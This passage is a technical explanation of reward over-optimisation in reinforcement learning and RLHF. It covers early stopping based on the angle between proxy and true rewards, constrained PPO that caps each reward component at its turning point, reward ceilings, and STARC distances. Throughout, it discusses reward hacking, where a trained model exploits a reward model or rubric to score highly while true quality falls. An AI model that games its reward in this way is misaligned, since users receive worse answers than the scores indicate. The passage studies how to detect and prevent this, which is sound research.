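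The proposition also covers the four-reply example, where the stopping rule ended with a worst-case improvement of 0.280 although the last leg would have raised it to 0.295. No mixture of the four replies scores higher on the objective than the one at the end of that leg. However, developers no longer have the assurance that true reward never falls along the way.

Anyone who implements this should measure the sideways distance within the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues also give a shorter form of the objective, which uses the perpendicular component of the whole occupancy measure, including a part that no policy can change. Taken literally, that form would choose the long answer in the three-reply example. Their experiments test only the stopping rule, not how well this alternative works.

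### The price of pessimism

The stopping rule uses only the proxy and the bound, so with a bound of 32°, the chatbot stops at the bend regardless of what people want. The next table compares three possibilities for what people want, all within the bound.

| True rewards (long, short, refusal) | Angle from proxy | True reward at the bend | True reward at the end | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
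| 0.9, 1, 0 | 28.6° | 0.9375 | 0.9 | +0.0375 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0° | 0.85 | 1 | −0.15 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 31.4° | 0.6625 | 1 | −0.3375 |

In the second row the proxy is exactly right, but stopping still gives 0.85 instead of 1, which loses about a third of the improvement available from the start. In the third row the proxy is wrong in a direction that makes further training more valuable, and stopping loses nine times as much as it gains in the first row.

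Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that stopping may lose true reward. They say that just past the stopping point, exactly one possible true reward would almost surely fall, while most others would rise. More of them can fall when the path bends sharply. In the triangle, the possible true rewards point in any direction up to 32° either side of the proxy, a range of 64°. The second leg lowers those in the 8.6° at one end of that range, or about 13%. If every direction were equally likely, continuing would raise the true reward 87% of the time. The rule makes sense only for developers who care much more about avoiding a decline than about missing gains.

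### Experiments in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues (2023) used environments small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy directly, without neural networks. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, where an agent moves one square at a time and the episode ends at either of two opposite corners. One version gave no penalty along a randomly drawn path between those corners. Another had a cliff along the bottom row, with a 50% chance of slipping off on any move beside it. They also used random environments with 2 to 512 states, and trees up to nine levels deep.

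In each environment, the experimenters drew two reward functions at random. They used one as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies, some very similar to the true reward and others unrelated to it. They then calculated a series of policies that became less random and more focused on the proxy, using two methods to control the randomness. One method added a bonus for unpredictable behaviour and gradually reduced it. The other chose actions with probabilities that depended increasingly steeply on their expected proxy return.

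This produced 30,400 data points, from which the 19.3% figure for Goodhart drops given earlier was calculated. The figure describes randomly drawn rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often a carefully designed proxy would fail. More distant proxies tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks, as the geometry predicts. But in separate experiments, the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop, and the number of states made no detectable difference.

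When the stopping rule had the correct angle, the drop disappeared in every case. The experimenters could calculate the angle because they had chosen both rewards. Theorem 1 guarantees this result for a correct angle, so the experiment mainly confirms that the rule works when implemented. It does not test whether developers could find the angle. In 320 cases, the calculation gave no result because of numerical instability.

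The true reward lost by using the rule instead of optimising the proxy fully is more informative. The losses below are for the first method of controlling randomness. Average losses under the other method differed by no more than about two percentage points.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | Middle half of cases | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0% to 14.9% | 43.0% |
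| Tree | 20.1% | 9.6% | 0.1% to 35.6% | 48.5% |
| Grid | 28.8% | 21.1% | 3.7% to 46.5% | 20.6% |
| Grid with a path | 41.2% | 36.1% | 7.6% to 70.0% | 62.4% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44.5% | 44.4% | 12.9% to 71.8% | 14.4% |

The loss averaged about 26% over all cases and both methods. In random environments, the loss was usually almost zero, but a minority of cases with large losses raised the mean. On the cliff, a typical run lost nearly half of its true reward. Every type of environment had at least one case in which stopping lost practically all of the true reward. Losses were smaller when the angle was small, but Karwowski and colleagues describe the overall size of the loss as somewhat surprising.

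Stopping should pay off more when full optimisation would have caused a large drop. To examine this, they fitted a straight line to the cases that had a drop:

$$\text{loss}=0.388-1.863\times\text{drop}.$$

Rewards here run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. The line predicts that stopping loses about 0.20 when the drop is 0.1 and gains about 0.17 when it is 0.3. The predicted gain is zero at a drop of $0.388/1.863$, or about 0.21, so on average stopping helps only if it prevents a larger drop.

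Drops of this size were probably uncommon. In a separate experiment on random environments, the average drop was about 0.02, including cases with no drop. The line also leaves out the four fifths of cases where true reward was highest at the end of the run, so stopping early could not have helped.

The line is only a rough guide for a single run, because it accounts for just 23% of the variation in losses. Part of the slope also arises because the drop and the loss both depend on the run's final true reward. If that reward is lower, the drop is larger and the loss from stopping is smaller, even if the rule stops at the same place. The line also cannot hold for very large drops, because stopping can recover at most the drop itself. If the drop and the loss are on the same scale, the line predicts a recovery larger than the drop whenever the drop exceeds 0.45.

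Karwowski and colleagues conclude that their methods are most useful when avoiding a decline is essential. The experiments support this, since ignoring the rule would have given a higher average true reward in most of these environments.

### Would the rule stop too early to be useful?

One commenter on the blog post by Karwowski and colleagues predicts that the rule would stop training too early to be useful, and gives the video game Mario as an example. Suppose the proxy gives Mario a point for each unit he moves right and subtracts a point for each unit he moves left. Early in training, Mario learns to move right more often, which makes him more likely to fall into a pit than he would be with random button presses. A reward for falling into pits would therefore rise at first, then fall once Mario learned to jump. The commenter argues that to protect every such reward, training would have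 to stop before Mario cleared the first obstacle.

Another commenter replies that the objection is at least partly right in spirit, but that the bound on the angle excludes rewards that conflict with the proxy as much as the reward for falling into pits does. The commenter adds that the objector seems to be thinking of gradients in the space of policies, whereas the rule measures movement in the space of occupancy measures, which reflect what Mario does over the whole game. In a footnote, the commenter calls how to constrain the angle "a pretty big question" and does not yet think highly of any of the existing ideas.

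Part of the objection still holds in a small invented version of the game. Suppose Mario can stand still, run into the pit or jump over it, and the proxy gives these outcomes 0, 2 and 3 points. A reward that gives a point only for falling into the pit is 79.1° from the proxy, so the reply is right that any smaller bound excludes it. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent first eliminates standing still, which leaves Mario clearing the pit 60% of the time and falling in 40% of the time. The next leg would replace falling with jumping, but the rule blocks it for any bound above 19.1°.

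This happens because the true reward might favour falling by a small margin, which is a much less extreme possibility than a reward for falling into pits. If a person only wanted Mario to leave his starting place, and did not care whether he then fell or jumped, their true reward would be 19.1° from the proxy. Some rewards at slightly larger angles favour falling, and the guarantee must hold for those too. Training therefore continues long enough for Mario to learn something, but he still falls into the pit in two games out of five. Preventing these falls requires a bound tight enough to establish that jumping is better than falling.

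### Measuring behaviour in larger systems

The test for each step requires the length of the projected proxy and the distance between two occupancy measures. The standard formula for the projection inverts a matrix with one row and one column for each state. This is easy for the largest grid in the experiments, which had 196 states, but with a million states the matrix would have a trillion entries. Karwowski and colleagues say the formula takes too much computation for environments with many states. They outline, but did not implement, an alternative that would train two potential-shaping functions against each other. One would be trained to remove the parts of the proxy that don't affect how policies rank, and the other to find any that remained.

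The path of steepest ascent is also hard to compute. Karwowski and colleagues say that they could not compute it exactly because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. A four-by-four grid with five actions has $5^{16}$ of them, or about 150 billion. They used the two series of decreasingly random policies as approximations, and ran exact steepest ascent only on an example with three states and two actions. The number of policies may not be the obstacle, since Chang and Murty's method works with the walls of the polytope instead of its corners, and this grid's polytope has at most 80 walls. But the number of walls becomes unmanageable when the states are all the texts that a language model could write.

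Sampling avoids the large matrices but can give a misleading distance. Suppose developers sample two sets of 1,000 complete replies from the same language model, and no reply appears twice. If each complete reply counts as one action, the two estimated occupancy measures are $\sqrt{2/1000}$, or about 0.045, apart, although the policy has not changed. Such errors inflate the distance in the denominator of the gain rate, so when the real change is small compared with the noise, the rule will tend to stop training too soon.

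No published study appears to test the angle rule on a deep neural network or a language model, although a search of recent preprints could have missed one. The closest work uses different signals. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises changes in the occupancy measure using the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when a policy favours behaviour that the reference policy rarely produced. Its experiments include traffic control, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, so occupancy measures have some use in larger systems. But the method limits movement away from a reference policy, and it assumes that the two rewards are correlated on that policy's behaviour.

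Early stopping has been applied to language models without using the angle. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a detector of reward hacking determined when to stop training Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, this substantially improved on ordinary RLHF and also beat RLHF with a KL penalty. The comparison shows that stopping a language model's training early can gain more than it loses, at least as judged by GPT-4, but it offers no guarantee about the true reward. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a simpler rule for computing systems that run many training jobs at once. The rule ends a job after a set number of consecutive falls in an evaluation score and keeps the best saved version of the model. It doesn't need an angle or an occupancy measure, but it needs an evaluation that tracks the true reward better than the proxy does, and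 it acts only after the score has begun to fall.

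## How can each part of a composite reward be capped at its turning point?

Developers who end a whole training run have to stop optimising every part of the reward at the same time, which works badly if the parts reach their turning points at different times. The numbers below are invented for the earlier example of a chatbot rewarded for politeness and relevance. Both reward scores rise throughout training, and the last three columns show how people would rate the answers if asked.

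| Training step | Politeness rating | Relevance rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 200 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 300 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 400 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The best single stopping time is step 200, with a total of 10. If training could hold politeness at its step-100 level while relevance kept improving, the total would reach 12.

Giving politeness a smaller fixed weight only slows its rise, so the best weight depends on how long the run will last. Moskovitz and colleagues instead find each component's turning point first, then adjust the weights during training.

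### Finding the turning points together

The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read part of a conversation and wrote the next reply, and two component rewards compared this reply with the one in the original conversation. METEOR measures how well the words, synonyms and phrasing match. For the intent reward, a classifier sorts replies into categories such as questions and statements of information, and the reward is 1 if the two replies fall into the same category and 0 otherwise.

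A third measure, the gold metric, stood in for the true reward. Half of it came from three standard measures of overlap with the original reply, and the other half from three measures of diversity, one of which was the length of the longest reply. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose these measures to make Goodhart's law hold for both components, not to model human preferences. They therefore built the rise and fall into the experiment, and their results don't show how often real dialogue rewards behave this way.

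They found the turning points in three steps.

1. Train the model on one component alone, with no KL penalty, and record both component scores and the gold metric along the way. Do the same for the other component. They ran each version five times.
2. Fit a surface that predicts the gold metric from the two component scores. They used a polynomial of degree 10.
3. Take the highest point of the surface as the joint turning point.

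The thresholds they used in training were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

It would be simpler to note where the gold metric peaks in each single-component run and skip the surface, but this can give the wrong caps when the components are correlated. In an invented example, let $x$ and $y$ be the component scores and let the true reward be

$$6x+6y-x^2-y^2-xy.$$

The last term is included because both components favour long answers, so a high score on one makes a high score on the other more harmful. Suppose that training on $x$ alone also raises $y$ by half as much, and vice versa. The true reward in the $x$ run is then $9x-1.75x^2$, which peaks when $x$ is about 2.57, and by symmetry the $y$ run peaks at the same value of $y$. Capping both scores at 2.57 yields a true reward of 11.0, compared with the maximum of 12 at $x=y=2$. The separate estimates are too high because each run reached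 its peak while the other score was still low.

The surface has its own weakness, because the best combination may lie between the paths the runs took. In the example, adding any multiple of $(2y-x)(2x-y)$ to the true reward changes nothing along either path, since one of the brackets is always zero there, but it changes the true reward at $x=y=2$ by four times that multiple. Two perfectly measured runs could therefore leave the height of the surface at the best point unknown. Real runs are noisy and cover a band instead of a line, and Moskovitz and colleagues hid the parts of the surface where they had few measurements. They describe this as purely heuristic, and they note that the maximum comes from the fitted surface, not from any policy that a run had produced.

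A surface with more than two components quickly becomes impractical. A polynomial of degree 10 has 66 coefficients for two components, 3,003 for five and 184,756 for ten. Developers could instead use a quadratic, which has only 66 coefficients for ten components, but it can have only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues proved that true reward changes direction at most once for methods with a single setting, such as the number of samples, but their theorem doesn't rule out several peaks when each component has its own cap. When Moskovitz and colleagues searched for thresholds during training, one run settled on a lower peak of their surface.

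### Training under constraints

Once the thresholds are known, training has to reach them. A constrained problem maximises one quantity while requiring others to meet set conditions. Let $v_i(\pi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ on component $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be that component's turning point. In the version that performed best, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; v_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(\pi)=\theta_i\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,N.$$

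Here $v_0$ is the negative of the KL divergence from the reference policy, so the model should change as little as possible while reaching the required scores. Moskovitz and colleagues take this idea from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who compare KL divergence to a resource that training uses up.

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraints in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\xi)=v_0(\pi)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i\bigl(v_i(\pi)-\theta_i\bigr).$$

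Each $\xi_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts as it goes. The policy moves to increase $L$ and the multipliers move to decrease it. When a score is below its threshold, the bracket is negative, so raising the multiplier decreases $L$. The update is

$$\xi_i\leftarrow\xi_i+\eta\,\bigl(\theta_i-v_i(\pi)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the score is too low, which makes that component count for more, and falls while the score is too high.

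Unlimited multipliers made training unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues squash them. For equality constraints they use the function tanh, which turns any number into a weight $w_i$ between −1 and 1. These weights then combine the advantages. An action's advantage is how much more reward follows from it than from the policy's average choice in the same situation. The mixed advantage is

$$A=\Bigl(N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\Bigr)A_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iA_i,$$

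where $A_0$ is the advantage for staying close to the reference policy. Training makes actions with a positive mixed advantage more likely.

Suppose the model currently averages 0.40 on intent and 0.25 on METEOR. Both multipliers start at zero, and the step size is 10. Intent is 0.08 below its threshold of 0.48, so its multiplier rises to 0.8. METEOR is 0.02 above its threshold of 0.23, so its multiplier falls to −0.2. After squashing, the weights are 0.664 on intent and −0.197 on METEOR. The weight on staying close to the reference policy is $2-0.664+0.197$, or 1.533.

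Suppose the model might produce either of two words next. The first has an advantage of 0.5 for intent, 0.2 for METEOR and −0.1 for staying close. Its mixed advantage is $0.332-0.039-0.153$, or about 0.14, so training makes it more likely. The second has an advantage of 0 for intent, 0.5 for METEOR and −0.1 for staying close. Its mixed advantage is about −0.25, so training makes it less likely, although a fixed positive weight on METEOR would have encouraged it.

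(The loss function in the paper also scales each multiplier's step by the slope of the squashing function. For tanh the slope is 1 at zero, so it makes no difference to this first step.)

### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four ways of using the turning points. Three add constraints to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. The fourth, PPO-SAT, has fixed weights and no multipliers.

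| Method | What it maximises | Condition on each component score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the scores to their turning points | None, but the reward penalises squared distance from the turning point |
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | At least the turning point |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | At most the turning point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Equal to the turning point |

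µ-PPO sets a floor. Its multipliers can add weight to a component but never subtract any. When METEOR reaches 0.25, above its floor of 0.23, the weight on METEOR shrinks towards zero, and training no longer rewards further increases. But it doesn't penalise them either, so METEOR can keep rising if the changes that improve intent also happen to raise it. The KL objective may pull the score back indirectly, because high scores usually take the model further from where it started. In ξ-PPO the weight can become negative, as METEOR's did in the calculation above, and training then pushes the score down.

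All-PPO sets a ceiling on each component's score. It can also push a score down, because its multipliers subtract weight from a component above its turning point. An inequality constraint therefore fails to cap a score only when it sets a floor instead of a ceiling. The drawback of All-PPO is that its objective and constraints conflict, since the weighted sum pushes the scores up until the ceilings push them back.

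PPO-SAT has a different problem if it uses the paper's example formula, which penalises the squared distance between a reward and its threshold. The intent reward for a single reply is either 0 or 1, and the threshold is 0.48, so a reply with the right intent is 0.52 away and one with the wrong intent is 0.48 away. If training applies the penalty to each reply, it always slightly favours the wrong intent, although the aim was to get the right intent 48% of the time. Constraints on averages avoid this problem. Moskovitz and colleagues give the formula only as one possibility, so their code may have worked differently.

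### Results with a small model

Moskovitz and colleagues trained each method for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. To keep the comparison fair, they chose the fixed weights for ordinary PPO and for PPO-SAT from ten preliminary runs each, the same number they used to find the turning points. µ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best gold scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end.

As the constraints required, ξ-PPO's component scores came close to both thresholds, All-PPO's stayed below them, and µ-PPO's reached or exceeded them. µ-PPO's intent score kept rising past its turning point, which may explain why the method finished slightly behind ξ-PPO. All-PPO did worse than both, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

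They also trained ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, using three seeds and the settings chosen for the original length. ξ-PPO was more stable, as one would expect if fixed weights suit only a particular run length.

Thresholds 10% below or above the estimated turning points (for intent, about 0.43 or 0.53 instead of 0.48) gave worse results. With the lower thresholds, the gold score rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With the higher thresholds, the KL objective had little effect on training, and the component scores rose past the point where they were useful. This is because, in the formula for the mixed advantage, both weights approach 1 if both scores stay below thresholds they cannot reach, so the weight on staying close to the reference policy approaches $2-1-1$, or zero. Overestimating the turning points can therefore remove the KL safeguard against over-optimisation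 as well as the caps.

The joint turning points also worked better than separately estimated ones, so the correlation between components made a practical difference here.

These results show that constrained training can make good use of known turning points, but they provide little evidence about the quality of the dialogue. The experiments used the same gold metric to set the thresholds and evaluate the results, and that metric mostly rewards overlap and variety. In one sample conversation, a speaker says they really wanted to get into New York University but were not accepted. The original reply expresses sympathy, while the reply from ξ-PPO is "What did you do?" Moskovitz and colleagues call for tests in more settings and with more components.

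### What the convergence results cover

Moskovitz and colleagues cite several convergence results for constrained training. If an algorithm could adjust the occupancy measure directly, the average of its policies and the average of its multipliers would approach a solution of the constrained problem. Training a neural network adjusts the policy instead, which makes the problem harder, but similar results exist for some algorithms. For one of these, after $K$ iterations, the bound on the shortfall in the objective is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ and the bound on the constraint violation is proportional to $1/K^{1/4}$. Running 16 times as many iterations would therefore cut the first bound to a quarter and the second to a half.

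These bounds do not limit regret on the true reward, which appears in neither the objective nor the violation in ξ-PPO. The objective is closeness to the reference policy, and the violation is the gap between the component scores and their thresholds. If developers set the intent threshold at 0.53 when the turning point is 0.48, a better algorithm will only reach the wrong score more reliably. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule also depends on an assumption, but if it holds, their theorem establishes what happens to the true reward, whereas no comparable theorem links the component caps to the true reward.

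Convergence of the averages also doesn't guarantee that the policy developers would actually use is near the solution, because scores and multipliers can keep oscillating around it. In an invented example, intent starts at 0.40 with a target of 0.48 and a multiplier of zero. Each step raises the score by half the multiplier and raises the multiplier by half the remaining gap. The score passes its target at step 4, but the multiplier has grown to 0.12 by then and keeps pushing the score up. The multiplier turns negative only at step 7, when the score has reached 0.65. Training then pushes the score down, and the same delay makes it overshoot in the other direction.

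Moskovitz and colleagues show an All-PPO run with large oscillations of this kind. They say the problem is worse when a threshold is in the middle of a reward's range, and that averaging over runs can hide it. They kept momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, low so that the multipliers would respond faster. They also measured violations with the rewards the model received, because the predicted rewards were inaccurate early in training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the convergence of the final policy itself, for RLHF with a minimum threshold on each constrained objective. Convergence would solve the oscillation problem, but the thresholds would still have to be chosen.

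### A steady proxy with a changing true reward

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested ξ-PPO on larger models, with less success. The language model had seven billion parameters, and the gold reward model was based on Llama3-8B. The proxies were three smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 30,000 preference pairs that the gold model labelled. The threshold was the most conservative turning point from several unconstrained runs.

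The constraint kept the proxy reward near this threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Training was also unstable, and reply length varied unpredictably. The paper concludes that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show where over-optimisation begins.

A constraint on the proxy can't distinguish between policies that have the same proxy reward but different true rewards. In the three-reply example used for the angle rule, true reward peaks at 0.9375 on the path of steepest ascent, when the proxy reaches 0.85. A chatbot that gives the long answer 85% of the time and otherwise refuses also has a proxy reward of 0.85, but its true reward is only 0.765.

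The turning point also depends on how training proceeds. Suppose that, for each proxy reward, training finds the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. At a proxy reward of 0.85, this policy gives the long answer 70.2% of the time, the short answer 24.7% and a refusal 5.1%, for a true reward of 0.878. On this path the true reward peaks at 0.907, when the proxy reaches about 0.95, so a cap of 0.85 taken from the other path would stop the improvement too soon. Both sets of ξ-PPO experiments had the same mismatch, because they measured turning points in runs without a KL penalty and applied them in runs that minimised KL divergence.

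The 2025 experiments only partly test component caps, because they used one reward model and so had no joint turning points to find. The experimenters also replaced tanh with a cut-off at −1 and 1, because their runs had few updates and tanh made the multipliers respond too slowly. They compared ξ-PPO with their own method, which discourages the model from using words that are improbable under the reward model's training data. Their method achieved the highest gold reward, but they had more reason to tune it carefully than to tune ξ-PPO.

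### Caps on individual answers

A cap on the average score lets high scores on some answers make up for low scores on others. Suppose the turning point is 5, and half of a model's answers score 2 while the other half score 8. The average is 5, which satisfies an equality constraint, even though the answers scoring 8 may exploit the reward model. If each answer's score is capped at 5 instead, every 8 counts as a 5. The average is then 3.5, and training can raise it only by improving the low-scoring answers.

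Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested reward ceilings on the two-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B. In one version, any score above 5.0 counted as 5.0. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from. A lower ceiling reduced the proxy reward but improved the win rate, much as a stronger KL penalty did.

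Their preferred method replaces the fixed ceiling with a curve that flattens gradually. If $r$ is the score of the model's answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, the training reward is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

An answer that scores the same as the reference earns a reward of 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher earns 0.98, so the first 2 points add 0.38 and the next 2 add only 0.10. After one pass through the training data, a model trained on this reward won 70.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, after adjusting for answer length. A model trained in the ordinary way with the same reward model won only 0.1%.

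Not every limit helped. When Fu and colleagues restricted each score to within one standard deviation of the running average, the model won no comparisons, and its answers grew to more than three times their original length. The moving limit probably contributed, because the permitted range rises with the model's scores. But it can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling the scores by their running minimum and maximum worked well, with a win rate of 67.0%.

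A fixed ceiling or a flattening curve weakens the incentive to go past a certain score, but it doesn't push scores back down as ξ-PPO does. Fu and colleagues used a single reward model, so they did not need a separate cap for each component.

### Thresholds in later multi-part rewards

Recent work on language models often gives each objective its own threshold, but most of these thresholds are minimums. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), one algorithm raises an objective's multiplier while that objective's average reward is below target, and never lets the multiplier go below zero. An objective that has passed its target gets no extra weight, but nothing pushes its reward back down. The algorithm builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*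 (2026) describes another way to add constraints to GRPO and discusses scaling the weights on the main reward and the constraints so that they add to 1.

Later methods that set a ceiling usually apply it to something undesirable. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limits the average score from a model that measures harm. During training, the multiplier rose while the harm score was above the limit and fell once it was below. Looser limits made the model more helpful but less harmless, and the experimenters chose a limit of 1.495 because it gave a good balance. That limit reflects a preference between helpfulness and harmlessness, not an estimate of where the harm score stops being accurate.

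*IR$^3$* (2026) comes closer to the original purpose. It splits a learned reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects exploitable features. One of its four proposed remedies caps the average of the exploitable part, using a multiplier that rises when the model exceeds the cap. Developers who could make this split correctly would not need to know the whole reward's turning point, but they would need to recognise which features the model is exploiting.

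*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds while a model generates answers, without further training, on the idea that some qualities only have to be good enough. In GPT-4's evaluation, about 90% of answers with a harmlessness reward above −12 were harmless, so pushing the reward much higher would bring little benefit. Such a threshold marks where improvement levels off, which may be well before the true reward begins to fall.

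Rubrics seem well suited to component caps because they already divide quality into separate criteria. Most current rubric methods, however, are designed to prevent high scores on easy criteria from hiding a failure on an important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines rewards that group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. These rules set minimum requirements and don't prevent the model from pursuing a criterion too far.

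*Focal Reward* (2026) instead estimates how far each criterion is from its maximum and uses that gap to decide how the criteria combine. If the best answers average 0.9 on one criterion and 0.3 on another, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.7. This shifts effort away from criteria the model has nearly mastered. But the estimate comes from the same judge that supplies the reward, so it shows how far the judge's score can still rise, not where the true reward starts to fall. A criterion could pass its turning point at 0.5 and still have a large estimated gap.

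Capping every criterion would not be enough if the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model could win under a rubric and still lose when equally capable judges compared whole answers without it. The judges applied the criteria correctly, but the rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance. Caps could limit this damage only if developers chose them using a measure that includes the missing qualities. Moskovitz and colleagues' procedure can do this, because a fall in the gold metric can show up in the surface whatever its cause. The procedure still needs a gold metric that captures what people want, and nobody appears to have tried the joint procedure on a modern language model with human ratings as the gold metric.

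## Can the distance between proxy and true reward be estimated from data?

Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain $\theta$, the bound that their stopping rule needs on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. If developers learned the proxy from data, they may be able to infer the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data. If they have an expensive way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement, they can measure the angle directly. The paper also sketches a training loop that improves the proxy whenever the rule would stop optimisation, but the loop relies on an oracle that always supplies a correct bound.

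A bound on the distance that is too high can only make training stop too soon, but one that is too low can leave developers no better off than with no stopping rule. An estimate that is right on average is therefore not good enough, because it could be too low about half the time.

### Distances that bound regret

For the details of measuring the angle, Karwowski and colleagues refer to earlier work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances between rewards that includes the projected angle. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison". A function $c$ removes differences that don't affect how policies rank, a norm $n$ (a measure of length) rescales what remains to length one, and a metric $m$ measures how far apart the results are:

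$$d(R_0,R_1)=m\!\left(\frac{c(R_0)}{n(c(R_0))},\;\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))}\right).$$

Applying $c$ removes potential shaping. It also removes differences in how a reward depends on the next state, provided the average stays the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 0 in one state and 2 in the other has the same average as a reward of 1 in both, so every policy's return is the same under either.

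If $c$ is the projection used for the angle rule and we measure lengths with the Euclidean norm, the distance is $2\sin(\theta/2)$. The two rewards in the three-reply chatbot example are 28.6° apart, which gives a distance of 0.49. Opposite rewards have a distance of 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance limits the harm that optimising the proxy can do. If the proxy ranks $\pi_B$ at least as high as $\pi_A$, then

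$$J_{R_0}(\pi_A)-J_{R_0}(\pi_B)\le U\cdot\Bigl(\max_\pi J_{R_0}(\pi)-\min_\pi J_{R_0}(\pi)\Bigr)\cdot d(R_0,R_1),$$

where $U$ depends on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the two rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. For any two rewards, there is a pair of policies for which moving from one to the other doesn't lower the proxy but costs at least that much true reward. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case. Any other distance with both properties can differ from these only by constant factors.

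Those constants can be large. For a single choice among $k$ actions, a short calculation with ordinary lengths shows that $U=\sqrt{k/2}$ is large enough and that anything much below $\sqrt{k}/2$ is too small. With 100 actions, $U$ is between 5 and 7.1. Using the larger figure, we can guarantee a loss of less than a tenth of the range only if the distance is below 0.014, an angle of 0.8°. With the 2.5 billion two-token replies mentioned earlier, the distance must be below 0.000003. These figures apply to training without early stopping. The stopping rule can protect true reward at much larger angles, but only if the bound is correct.

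### What it takes to compute one

Skalse and colleagues give a version of $c$ that is practical to compute. Choose any fixed policy $\pi$, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be its average return from state $s$ under the reward $R$. Then

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr],$$

where $S'$ is the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a single choice, with a policy that picks every action equally often, this just subtracts the average score, as we did for the chatbot. In larger environments, developers can train a neural network to estimate $V^\pi$ and sample the transitions, so they don't need to know the transition probabilities.

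In small random environments, STARC distances tracked regret better than EPIC, an older distance. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for one STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. Skalse and colleagues also estimated distances by sampling in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves towards a target, comparing the original reward with four others.

| Other reward | Exact distance | Estimated distance | Angle implied by the estimate |
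|---|---|---|---|
| Original plus potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 | 53° |
| Original plus a second, less important target | Not given | 1.26 | 78° |
| Random | About 1.41 expected | 1.38 | 87° |
| Negative of the original | 2 | 1.71 | 117° |

The estimates rank the four rewards correctly, which is enough for choosing the best of several proxies, but they are too inaccurate for a stopping rule. Even a perfect proxy would get a bound of 53°, so training would stop once the gain rate fell below 80% of the length of the projected proxy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise inflates the distances because the calculation adds up absolute values. But this doesn't explain why the estimate for the opposite reward is too small. A better explanation may be that independent errors weaken the correlation between the two rewards and pull every distance towards 1.41.

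These experiments also had a formula for the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which introduced EPIC, acknowledges that comparisons with the true reward are rarely possible outside benchmarks. It suggests instead grouping reward models trained with different methods or data, because a larger group is more likely to be correct. That helps if the models make independent mistakes, but models trained on data that left out the same behaviour could all agree and be wrong about it.

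### A rare action that the data almost miss

Suppose developers have experts who can judge the true reward of any action, and ask them to judge a sample of the system's current actions. In the following invented example, the system makes a single choice among 100 actions.

| Actions | Number | True reward | Proxy reward | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 1 | 1 | 49.995% |
| Useless | 49 | 0 | 0 | 49.995% |
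| Harmful | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.01% |

The proxy is right about 99 of the actions and badly wrong about one, which appears once in 10,000 samples. The natural estimate of the angle comes from the correlation between the two rewards in the data. If $q$ is the harmful action's share of the data and the other two groups are equally common, this correlation is

$$\frac{1-9q}{1+9q}.$$

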